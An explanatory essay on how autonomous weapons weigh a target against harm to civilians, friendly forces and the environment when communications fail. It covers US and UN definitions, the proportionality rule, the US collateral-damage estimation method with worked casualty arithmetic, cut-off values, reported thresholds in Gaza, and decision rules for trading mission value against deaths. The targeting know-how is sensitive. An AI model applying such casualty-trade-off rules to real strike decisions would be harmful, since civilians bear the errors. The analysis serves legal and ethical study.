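# How autonomous weapons weigh a target against civilians, friendly forces and the environment when communications fail

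## What is an autonomous weapon deciding when it attacks?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft, since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how it works: a sailor normally controls the gun directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track and engage. (Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons.)

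Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC also warns of a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use these weapons and against which targets.

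Looser limits on an autonomous weapon change what it has to decide. When a gun fires at a missile over open sea, there is little to weigh, because few bystanders are nearby and holding fire may mean losing the ship. Choosing to attack a vehicle parked near houses also means deciding how much harm to other people is acceptable to destroy it. Saying that a weapon "decides" this is shorthand for software computing a result from sensor data and stored instructions, and the weapon acting on that result before anyone checks it.

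### Who selects the target

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous system can select targets itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous system can too, but it is designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is a Phalanx in automatic mode with a sailor watching. A semi-autonomous system, once activated, is supposed to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

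The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific" group, but does not count a model of tank as one. So an operator who orders an aircraft to destroy the launcher in a given photograph has selected a target, while one who orders it to destroy any launcher of that type in the valley has left the selection to the software.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The department counts them as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. These tactics can't guarantee that result, and they are more likely to achieve it with a bridge than with a vehicle that can drive away while the missile is in the air.

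States have no binding common definition of an autonomous weapon, but they have had a working one since September 2026. It came out of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the expert group in those talks (the CCW GGE on LAWS), covered any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft did not exclude a system merely because a person had set the parameters of its targets.

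Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin that follows the talks, ranked the verb "identify" among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, when the chair's text had only "select and engage". If a weapon must perform every listed function to count as an autonomous weapon, each added verb narrows the definition.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the wording as descriptive only. Anews reported that the review conference ended in November without opening treaty negotiations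 and gave the experts two more years. The same aircraft could still fall into different categories under the American and international definitions, because the US category of semi-autonomous weapons is based on what users intend a weapon to attack.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a mobile missile launcher. People live in houses close to the launcher's last known position, and a fuel store stands on a riverbank nearby. A friendly patrol is somewhere in the area. On the way, the aircraft loses radio contact.

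The case is invented, but military planners would recognise it. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, set governments a similar problem in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. In their scenario, the attacker may strike a mobile air-defence launcher in a city only after positively identifying it. They offer questions and conditions but no legal conclusions. The scenario is useful for seeing where an attack can go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how well any weapon performs.

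An attack of this kind has six steps. The aircraft must first find a candidate in its sensor data, perhaps a heat signature or a radar transmission. It must then determine whether the candidate is a launcher or a lorry, a decoy or a civilian transmitter. This can be hard even with good equipment. In Persi Paoli and colleagues' city scenario, the launcher's radar transmits only briefly, and in the adverse version rooftop antennas transmit on the same frequencies.

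The next step is tracking, which means following the same object as it moves. If the track breaks among civilian traffic, the vehicle that emerges from behind a building may be a different one, and identification has to start again. Then comes the decision whether to attack this object now, with this munition and from this direction, or to hold fire. The strike consists of releasing the munition and guiding it to impact. Finally, a person or a machine has to assess whether the launcher still works and what else the explosion reached. This assessment helps determine whether to fire again. It also matters to investigators, who need a record of how the system identified and ranked its targets.

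The US definitions leave a machine free to do most of this even in a weapon that does not count as autonomous.

| Step | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine may do it | Machine |
| Identify | Machine may do it | Machine |
| Track | Machine may do it | Machine |
| Decide | Operator selects the target; machine may rank selected targets and time the shot | Machine selects the target, within limits that people set beforehand |
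| Strike | Machine may guide the munition to impact | Machine |
| Assess | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

The two columns differ only in how the target is selected. An operator may select it in a moment from a list of objects that software has already found and labelled, with little besides the software's output to go on. The difference is even smaller in the example, because the launcher can move during the flight even if the operator chose it before take-off. Once the radio fails, the software alone must determine whether the vehicle under the camera is the one the operator chose.

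Public debate often describes the human role as "in the loop" (a person approves each attack), "on the loop" (a person watches and can intervene) or "out of the loop". Horowitz would drop these terms, noting that the US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and never mentions a human in the loop. He imagines an air battle with communications cut off, in which a missile searches for its own target and nobody can recall it after launch. In his view, human judgement is still present and a person is accountable for the outcome, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile.

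That seems right about who answers for the attack, but it leaves open who weighs the harm. According to Anews's outline of the subject, the person using an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander cannot weigh the danger to a particular household if she doesn't know the strike will land beside it. She can instead weigh the danger in advance for every place and time her order covers, or set limits for the software to apply on the spot, but if she does neither, nobody weighs it.

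How much people can judge in advance depends on the setting. Horowitz finds autonomy easier to justify for weapons used against ships or aircraft on a "cleaner" battlefield than for a ground tank that could encounter almost anything.

### What there is to weigh

One side of the decision is the target's value, meaning how much destroying it would change the fighting. That value varies with circumstances. A launcher about to fire is worth more than one with a broken engine, and a decoy is worth almost nothing.

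The weapon has to weigh it against harm to non-combatants, who include civilians, medical staff, and fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. Here, the people in the houses and anyone on the road are at risk. The attack could also harm friendly forces, in this case the patrol, and the environment, since a fire or leak at the fuel store could foul the river well beyond the blast. The U.S. Department of Defense's weapon safety rules cover unintended death and injury, as well as unintended damage to equipment, property and the environment. Losing the aircraft would cost money and make it unavailable for the next mission, and the wreck may come down on somebody or end up in enemy hands.

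The harm from not attacking a target depends on more than the target's value. If the launcher will still be alone in an open field tomorrow, waiting does little harm, even though the launcher is as valuable as ever. If it is about to fire, or to drive in among more houses, waiting may do a great deal of harm. Persi Paoli and colleagues include this in their scenario as time pressure, where delay lets the launcher move into areas that are harder to strike. The Department of Defense makes a related point in its definition of failure, explaining that reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

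These quantities have no common unit, and different people bear them. The law of armed conflict settles part of the problem, and the ICRC is clear that its rules apply to weapons that use artificial intelligence as they do to any other. Three duties matter most:

- Distinction obliges an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the military advantage expected.
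- Precautions oblige an attacker to take feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that has become unlawful.

Distinction prohibits any attack aimed at civilians, however large the gain. Weighing comes in with proportionality, which compares the expected gain from an attack with the incidental harm to civilians. Precautions are the steps taken around that judgment, and they raise the most concrete questions in the city scenario. What does the weapon do if it cannot detect its target? Can it detect that civilians have moved into the area and suspend the attack? What protects them once contact with the weapon is lost?

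The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present, Persi Paoli and colleagues report. That would rule out their use in the example. Many governments have not accepted this limit, so how to weigh a target against harm to civilians is still a practical problem.

### Lost link, degraded sensing, degraded services

At least three different things can fail when an autonomous weapon loses communications, and each leaves the aircraft with different resources. Accounts of autonomous weapons in difficult conditions often treat "loss of communications" as a single problem. The Department of Defense's definition of failure also lists communications degradation, jamming (drowning out a radio or navigation signal), spoofing (replacing the signal with a false one) and decoys together. That is reasonable in a rule about preventing accidents,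 where every cause matters, but it is less helpful for working out what the aircraft should do.

Lost link is the state in which a remote or autonomous system can no longer exchange messages with its operator. Its cameras, radar and navigation may all still work perfectly, but the operator can no longer confirm the target or cancel the attack, and nobody can tell the aircraft that the patrol has changed its route. An operator-supervised weapon, one of the categories above, therefore becomes an autonomous weapon until the link is restored.

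Sensing is degraded when smoke, haze, reflections or tall buildings spoil the aircraft's image, or when a decoy imitates the target. Even with a perfect radio link, the operator receives the same poor image. The operator can use other intelligence or decide to wait, but cannot restore detail that the sensor never captured.

Degraded services are faults in information the aircraft receives from sources other than its operator, mainly satellite navigation and map updates. Their effects are less obvious. An aircraft with a good camera and a wrong position may correctly recognise a launcher but misjudge whether the launcher is inside the area where the commander allowed an attack. An old map may mark a building as an empty warehouse after families have moved in. Spoofing is especially hard to deal with because the false position it creates may look normal, whereas software can detect the loss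 of signal caused by jamming.

An enemy who jams the radio has good reason to jam satellite navigation too, so both may well fail together. The two failures still need separate treatment, which the city scenario allows. Persi Paoli and colleagues independently vary the reliability of intelligence, the performance of sensors, electronic clutter and the presence of civilians, and give each a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain setting. The uncertain setting is a distinct problem rather than a midpoint between the other two. In thick haze, the system can at least detect that its image of the target is poor. But when two sensors disagree about a vehicle that may be a decoy, each may report high confidence, and nothing on board may show which is wrong.

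In the example, only the radio has failed so far. The camera may show the houses as clearly as before, while the last report of the patrol's position gets older with every minute of flight.

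## How much civilian harm may an attack cause, and can a machine estimate it?

After losing communications, the aircraft may find the launcher parked closer to houses than anyone expected. The proportionality rule can permit an attack that would kill some of the people inside, and no treaty sets a numerical limit on those deaths. Armed forces have nevertheless developed detailed procedures for predicting civilian casualties and deciding who may approve an attack expected to cause them, and software already does part of the predicting.

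### What proportionality requires

The proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage it is likely to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to apply this rule and to cancel an attack that turns out to violate it. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross lists a nearly identical rule as customary law, which binds states whichever treaties they have joined.

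Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, explains how lawyers read these words. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A general hope of damaging the enemy's economy does not count. Within those limits, a target's value depends on the attacker's plan. One tank may matter little until it blocks the road that an offensive needs, and it matters little again if the commander picks another road. When an attack consists of coordinated strikes in several places, lawyers judge the advantage of the attack as a whole.

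The legal rule counts harm to civilians and civilian objects on the other side of the comparison. On the reading Zając follows, it doesn't count harm to wounded soldiers lying among comrades who are still fighting, although other rules protect them. The friendly patrol in the example doesn't count as collateral damage either.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what the commander had good reason to expect beforehand, not on its results. If a strike kills twenty people when the commander had good reason to expect two deaths, the commander has not necessarily broken the rule. An attack expected to kill twenty for a trivial gain breaks it even if the bomb fails to explode. If legality depended on results, it would be partly a matter of luck, and nobody could know at the time of firing whether an attack was lawful.

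Courts and lawyers compare an attacker's judgement with that of a "reasonable military commander". In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Some scholars think a target's value depends on the attacking commander's own state of mind. Zając would apply the reasonable-commander standard to the target's value too, so an officer could not justify deaths by his irrational attachment to a useless hill.

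This standard is harder to apply when the link is lost, because the latest evidence is available to the machine, which has no legal duty, but not to the person legally required to make the judgment.

### Why the law gives no exchange rate

A commander can sometimes estimate how many people a strike will kill, but can rarely tell how many lives it will save. Even if she could, people would still disagree about how to weigh the two. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, thinks a state must weigh its soldiers' lives and those of enemy civilians roughly equally, but adds that nobody can be that precise. On his view, killing many more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is clearly wrong, but killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not clearly wrong.

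Other kinds of harm make the problem worse. Zając suggests that people could reasonably disagree over whether saving Notre-Dame cathedral is worth one life or ten, though almost everyone would reject a thousand. He thinks it would be a sign of insanity to claim that saving one life justifies making seven families homeless but not eight. Reasonable people can rule out the extremes, but their answers may still differ tenfold.

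The drafters of the protocol knew this and prohibited "excessive" harm without defining a ratio. The resulting rule is permissive. The legal scholar Gary Solis reads it to mean that close cases are not violations, and the statute of the International Criminal Court treats an attack as a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. Adil Haque, another legal scholar, would reverse the burden on ethical grounds. He argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so an attacker in doubt should hold fire.

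Attempts to turn the rule into a grid still rely on vague categories. J. D. Wright proposes classing both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. The grid permits an attack with substantial advantage and marginal harm, and prohibits the reverse. Somebody must still decide whether four expected deaths are "marginal" or "moderate" harm, and a finer grid by the roboticist Ronald Arkin has the same problem.

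### How the US military estimates harm

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm a strike will cause. The US military published its method in February 2009 as an instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), which replaced separate documents from 2007. The 2015 edition appears to be the latest whose full text is public. A classified edition has since replaced it and changed at least one important part, the casualty cut-off value.

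The 2015 method starts from five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or angle of attack spare them and still achieve the attack's aim? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Is that number excessive relative to the expected advantage, or high enough to need approval from a higher command?

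To answer the second question, an analyst draws a circle around the point of aim, or a band around the outline of a larger target. The radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with the likely error in where it lands. That error comes from guidance and from uncertainty about the target's true position, and the analyst combines the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90 percent of weapons land within 6 metres of the aim point and the target's position is known to within 8 metres with the same confidence, the total error is 10 metres. If no civilian object lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level.

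| Level | What the analyst brings in | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and lawfulness of the target, hazards nearby, and one radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A general radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | The particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That weapon, used as analysed |
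| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings | Usually a warhead that explodes below ground or inside the target |
| 5 | The number of people likely to be present, by time of day | An attack at times when the estimate does not exceed the cut-off value |

A "low" result still allows some risk of injury. At the first three levels, it means that an unprotected person standing outside the radius has less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds. At level 4, the concern shifts to collapsing buildings, and "low" means less than 1 percent structural damage from the blast. This level assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls shield them from fragments. If civilians are known to be outdoors, the case moves to level 5.

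Each level also restricts the attacker more than the one before. A smaller warhead or a buried explosion may spare the houses but leave the launcher working, and a prescribed approach may expose the crew to enemy fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the method as a way of balancing the risks to civilians, to the mission and to the attacker's own forces.

Only level 5 produces a number of casualties. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

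casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The population density comes from a regional table of how many people typically occupy 1,000 square feet of a house, school, shop or hospital by day, at night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings with any part in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings touched only by the outer half.

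As an example with invented figures, suppose three houses stand near the launcher, each with 2,000 square feet of floor, half of it within the outer part of the radius. The table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The night estimate is 3 × 1 × 6 × 0.25 = 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5. The day estimate is 1.5, rounded up to 2. If the cut-off value is 3, the launcher can be attacked only by day.

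If the launcher stops a few metres closer, so that a corner of each house falls within the inner half, the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1 and the daytime estimate from 2 to 6, even if the affected floor area stays the same. The previously permitted attack now needs higher approval, which an aircraft without a radio cannot request.

For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs allow an alternative that would suit such an aircraft better. Analysts can draw the radius around the houses along the target's likely route instead of around the target itself. Hitting the vehicle inside any of those areas would give a "high" result, and hitting it outside them a "low" one. People could prepare this map before take-off, leaving the aircraft to predict where the vehicle will be when the weapon explodes. That prediction is still uncertain because the munition takes time to arrive and the driver may turn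 suddenly, so the Joint Chiefs require a margin.

### What the estimate leaves out

The arithmetic of estimating civilian harm is easy to automate, and Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes two generations of US software that have done so. It is harder to determine whether the estimate resembles what happens on the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge its limits and tell analysts never to present it as a precise "casualty count".

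The method's largest omission in the example is people passing through, because it does not count drivers, pedestrians or anyone else whose presence the analyst cannot predict with reasonable certainty. It also assumes that weapons and their guidance work as designed. It does not count secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or military fuel tanks, and a missile launcher may carry both. The method does not cover tank cannon, many helicopter rockets or aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, because the danger to bystanders depends mainly on where the rounds land. A ground robot armed with a gun might therefore need no formal estimate, although the law would still apply to it.

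If a strike cuts off a city's electricity, people may die later because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając argues that attackers must count such deaths, and proposes giving the weapon a database of power stations, waterworks and hospitals and strictly limiting attacks near them. The American worksheet includes casualties from toxic plumes and floods, but has no entry for deaths caused by a power cut.

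According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction, experience from operations shows that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. This may matter more than any of the exclusions above. The estimate cannot catch a misidentification, because it begins only after someone has identified the target. If a supposed launcher is actually a civilian lorry, a correctly calculated estimate of zero casualties among people nearby still leaves out the driver.

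A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how several gaps can combine. Defense Daily, citing military records, reports that an aircraft dropped one guided bomb with a delayed fuze on a building to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that the Pentagon said Islamic State fighters had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known.

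The Pentagon and its critics disagree about whether the method can be tested, so it is hard to tell whether Mosul was an exception. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that so many factors cause civilian casualties that statistics on the effect of a single tool are generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics are both practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual harm. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, said the military had stopped the ground investigations that could have let it compare the two. When he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures to estimate where people were.

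Lewis and Garlasco's argument is stronger. Many causes affect road deaths too, but safety engineers still compare predicted crashes with real ones. Without a similar comparison for strikes, nobody knows whether the estimates are too high or too low. Garlasco pointed out that both errors matter, since estimates that are too high may stop lawful strikes.

The method also depends on trained people. When time is short, aircrew or controllers on the ground may make a "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a degraded mode with more risk. The Joint Chiefs want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain and do not normally allow level 4 analysis in the field. An aircraft that makes its own estimate after losing contact would be working under field conditions without that analyst.

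### The casualty cut-off value

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the 2015 method, it appeared in the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how it may use force. If the estimate exceeded the value, the defence secretary or the president had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that decision. The value determined who could approve an attack, but did not make the attack lawful or unlawful. A strike expected to kill one civilian could fall below the value and still be disproportionate if the target had no military worth.

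Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traces the practice to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that a drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten was certain they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him. Months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to agree on cut-off values in advance, partly so that lawyers could not overrule a commander who stayed within them.

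The limit varied with the target and the politics of the war. Officers worked with a limit of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. For most targets, the limit stayed at zero during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the military loosened its rules at the end of 2016. Permission to exceed the limit was sometimes easy to get. Gersten said that when he phoned to ask for a limit of 15 in the campaign against Islamic State, his superior agreed every time.

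The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its method because, its spokesman said, it found them neither effective nor useful. The 2015 text is out of date on this point. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, objected that low values had protected civilians by making commanders stop and think, though Defense Daily printed no figures to support this. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a value of zero had backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both effects are possible, but neither man's evidence shows which was larger.

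### Can people set the limit and leave the counting to software?

Zając's case for autonomous weapons rests on dividing the proportionality test into three parts. The attacker estimates the harm to civilians, assesses the military advantage, and then decides whether the harm is excessive. Different people already do these jobs. A general, for example, may rely on an analyst's estimate without knowing how to produce one. Zając argues that software could therefore make the estimate, while people assess the advantage and set a limit on acceptable harm before launch. The weapon would then compare the estimate with that limit. He says that software without human-level understanding could not judge whether the harm is excessive.

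He proposes three ways to use such a weapon. The most cautious is to send it only where there are no civilians, which would still allow most fighting at sea and nearly all of it in the air. A commander could also set the acceptable harm for a particular target before the mission, much as commanders do for human pilots. That judgement would expire after hours or perhaps a day, depending on the target. A railway line that matters to enemy supply today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building can stop being key to a defence within an hour.

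Zając's third and most disputed proposal covers whole classes of target. Every few days, commanders would set a limit on how many civilian deaths destroying, say, a tank in a given sector could justify. The weapon would search for tanks and attack unless its estimate of civilian deaths exceeded that limit. Zając thinks this would make it more cautious than a human crew, because commanders would base the limit only on the value of destroying any tank, and ignore any extra value a particular tank might have at that moment.

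John Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, suggested a different division of labour in a 2006 presentation, in which machines would target other machines and people would target people. That would leave machines with fewer decisions about human life. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has long opposed autonomous weapons, writes in *Killing Made Easy* that the idea belongs to "mythical artificial intelligence". He points out that a weapon usually has a person holding it, and that an enemy could put weapons on the roof of a school. His objection is strongest for rifles and weaker for a radar in open country. A launcher, which normally has a crew, falls in between.

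Sharkey's main objection is that the legal rule of proportionality is too imprecise to program, because no known metric measures military advantage or compares it with the deaths of children. He adds that the value assigned to a target must fall as the chance that it isn't there rises. According to reporting he cites, operators of a US drone in Afghanistan once mistook a man for bin Laden and killed three people who turned out to be gathering scrap metal.

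Zając could accept most of this, since his plan has a person set the limit on civilian deaths, and Sharkey grants that commanders make such subjective decisions almost daily. Sharkey's point about uncertainty is harder for Zając to accommodate. A commander who accepts three deaths to destroy a launcher has not agreed to three deaths to destroy a vehicle that has only a 50 percent chance of being one. Unless the limit falls as confidence in the identification falls, the software will apply her judgement to a risk she never considered.

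Critics also object that military advantage changes too quickly to be determined beforehand. The legal scholar Marcus Wagner wrote that nobody can know in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając replies that this value can't be determined months ahead but often can be hours ahead, since otherwise nobody could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. The comparison works for short delays, but a shell lands within minutes near a place that someone chose, while an aircraft may search for hours and find the launcher somewhere the commander didn't anticipate.

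Zając concedes that a weapon may miss a change that would eliminate the advantage, for example if the enemy is about to surrender or the tank has broken down. He compares it to a human crew that has lost contact and acts on old orders. The comparison is fair for news that could only have arrived by radio, but weaker for things the crew could have seen, such as an abandoned tank with its hatches open. Even so, crews miss such things too.

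Other critics deny that the proportionality test can be divided. Daniele Amoroso, an expert in international law, warns that assigning numerical values would turn a moral judgement into mere counting. Human Rights Watch argued similarly in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that proportionality takes more than balancing quantities and that no program could reproduce the human judgement involved. The ICRC objects instead that the people who plan and launch an attack cannot transfer their legal duties to a machine, and that their assessment holds only as long as the circumstances behind it do.

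Zając replies to Amoroso that doctors in triage use rules written beforehand to decide whom to treat first, and nobody thinks them inhuman for it. He also thinks it is probably possible to put bounds on a target's worth. In his view, killing one civilian to destroy a tank is acceptable in most circumstances, but killing a hundred is not. If people could not make even that judgement, commanders could not apply the proportionality rule either.

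His reply shows that people can set limits in advance for some attacks, but not that a machine can carry out the rest of the test. Zając describes estimating harm as "physics, not ethics". That fits the calculation of a blast radius, but the American method also requires the number of people inside the houses, which has come from population tables, old censuses and surveillance when the weather allowed it. Faster software does not solve the problem of counting them.

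### The reported thresholds in Gaza

Limits on civilian deaths based on a target's rank may already have guided strikes in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets based in Israel, published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said marked people as suspected militants. According to their sources, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

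Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to the outlets, officers approved the targets and aircrews carried out the strikes. Some sources said they spent only about 20 seconds checking each name before approving it.

The sources also said the army used software to estimate how many civilians were in a home. The software took the number of residents registered there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If the army believed that half the neighbourhood's residents had gone, a house with ten registered occupants was counted as having five. This method may be badly wrong for one building even when it is accurate for the district, since families who stay often take in others.

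The army denied the central claims in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. The evidence for the thresholds is anonymous testimony, which the army disputes. If the testimony is accurate, people chose the thresholds, as Zając would require. But they applied them to a class of people whose individual importance could vary widely, and they used a count of residents that might be wrong for any given house.

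## How can an order to destroy and its limits be combined in one decision rule?

After the radio fails, the aircraft still has an order to destroy the launcher and limits on the harm it may cause. Its software has to combine the two in a single decision. Researchers have studied such decisions mostly for robots, power grids and financial portfolios, and four kinds of rule recur in their work.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. The aircraft can attack once, with a large or a small weapon, or hold fire. Destroying the launcher adds 10 points, and each friendly casualty subtracts 20.

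| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths | Expected friendly casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weapon | 0.9 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Small weapon | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Expected", written E[ ] in the formulas below, means the average over many repetitions of the same attack. P( ) is a probability, V is the target's value, p is the chance of destroying it, C is the number of civilian deaths and F is the number of friendly casualties.

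| Rule | Which option the software chooses | What people must set, besides V |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The highest V·p − 20·E[F] − w·E[C] | The cost w of a civilian death |
| Hard constraint | The highest V·p − 20·E[F] among options with E[C] ≤ c | The cap c |
| Strict ranking | The lowest E[C], with V·p − 20·E[F] used only to break ties | The order of the goals |
| Probability limit | The highest V·p − 20·E[F] among options with P(C ≥ k) ≤ δ | The number of deaths k and the probability δ |

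### A weighted sum of gains and harms

The standard formula for assigning weapons to targets has no term for civilians. As *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes it, a planner multiplies each target's value by the chance that at least one weapon hits it, adds up the results, and looks for the highest total that the stock of weapons allows. If two shots each have a 0.6 chance of hitting, the chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a target worth 10 adds 10 × 0.84 = 8.4 to the total. In *Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets*, Bogdanowicz and Patel (2015) estimated the harm to friendly and neutral parties from a finished assignment of this kind. Planners can use an estimate made at that stage to reject an assignment, but it doesn't help the software find a less harmful one.

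A weighted sum puts the harm into the same score as the gain. If each civilian death costs w points, the options in the example score:

- large weapon: 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 − 4w = 8.6 − 4w
- small weapon: 0.6 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 − 0.5w = 5.8 − 0.5w
- holding fire: 0

The software chooses the large weapon if w is below 0.8 and the small one if w is from 0.8 to 11.6. It holds fire if w is above 11.6.

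If someone raises the launcher's value from 10 to 100, perhaps because it threatens a headquarters, the scores become 89.6 − 4w and 59.8 − 0.5w. The large weapon now scores higher whenever w is below about 8.5. A machine with w = 5 therefore switches from the small weapon to the large one, and expected civilian deaths rise from 0.5 to 4 even though w hasn't changed. The law also lets a more important target justify more harm, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but whoever sets the target's value is also deciding how many civilians may die in the attack.

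In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, propose a score of this kind for military systems, which they call a "goal function". Legislators would supply the ethical goals, the government and military authorities would supply the rules of engagement, and the commander would set the weights for the mission. The researchers prefer this to a list of rules because nobody can write a rule for every situation, and because conflicting rules force a trade-off anyway. The commander would see the chosen course of action with an explanation and could veto it. If an aircraft has no radio, the commander can't veto its choice, so it depends entirely on its weights.

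A weighted sum can also fail to select the best option within a limit, whatever weight is put on civilian deaths. Suppose the example also includes a medium weapon with a 0.7 chance of success, 2 expected civilian deaths and 0.015 expected friendly casualties. With the launcher worth 10, it scores 6.7 − 2w. At w = 0.8, the large and small weapons tie on 5.4 and the medium one scores 5.1. The large weapon beats it at any lower weight, and the small one beats it at any higher weight. Yet under a limit of two expected civilian deaths, the medium weapon would be the best one the commander could allow.

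Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a simple problem with one variable. As the weight rises, the solution jumps from ignoring the limit to being much stricter than required, and no weight makes it meet the limit exactly. They write about training neural networks, and they would keep weights for soft preferences but not for requirements that people consider non-negotiable.

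### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that applies no matter how much breaking it would gain. If the large weapon would exceed a cap of one expected civilian death, the software fires the small one, whether the launcher is worth 10 or 100. The legal duty of distinction is a hard constraint.

A fixed cap fits proportionality less well, because how much harm is excessive depends on the military advantage. If the launcher has broken down and is worth only 1 point, the small weapon still scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 before civilian harm is counted. This is higher than the score for holding fire, so the software fires at a target of almost no value despite an expected 0.5 civilian deaths.

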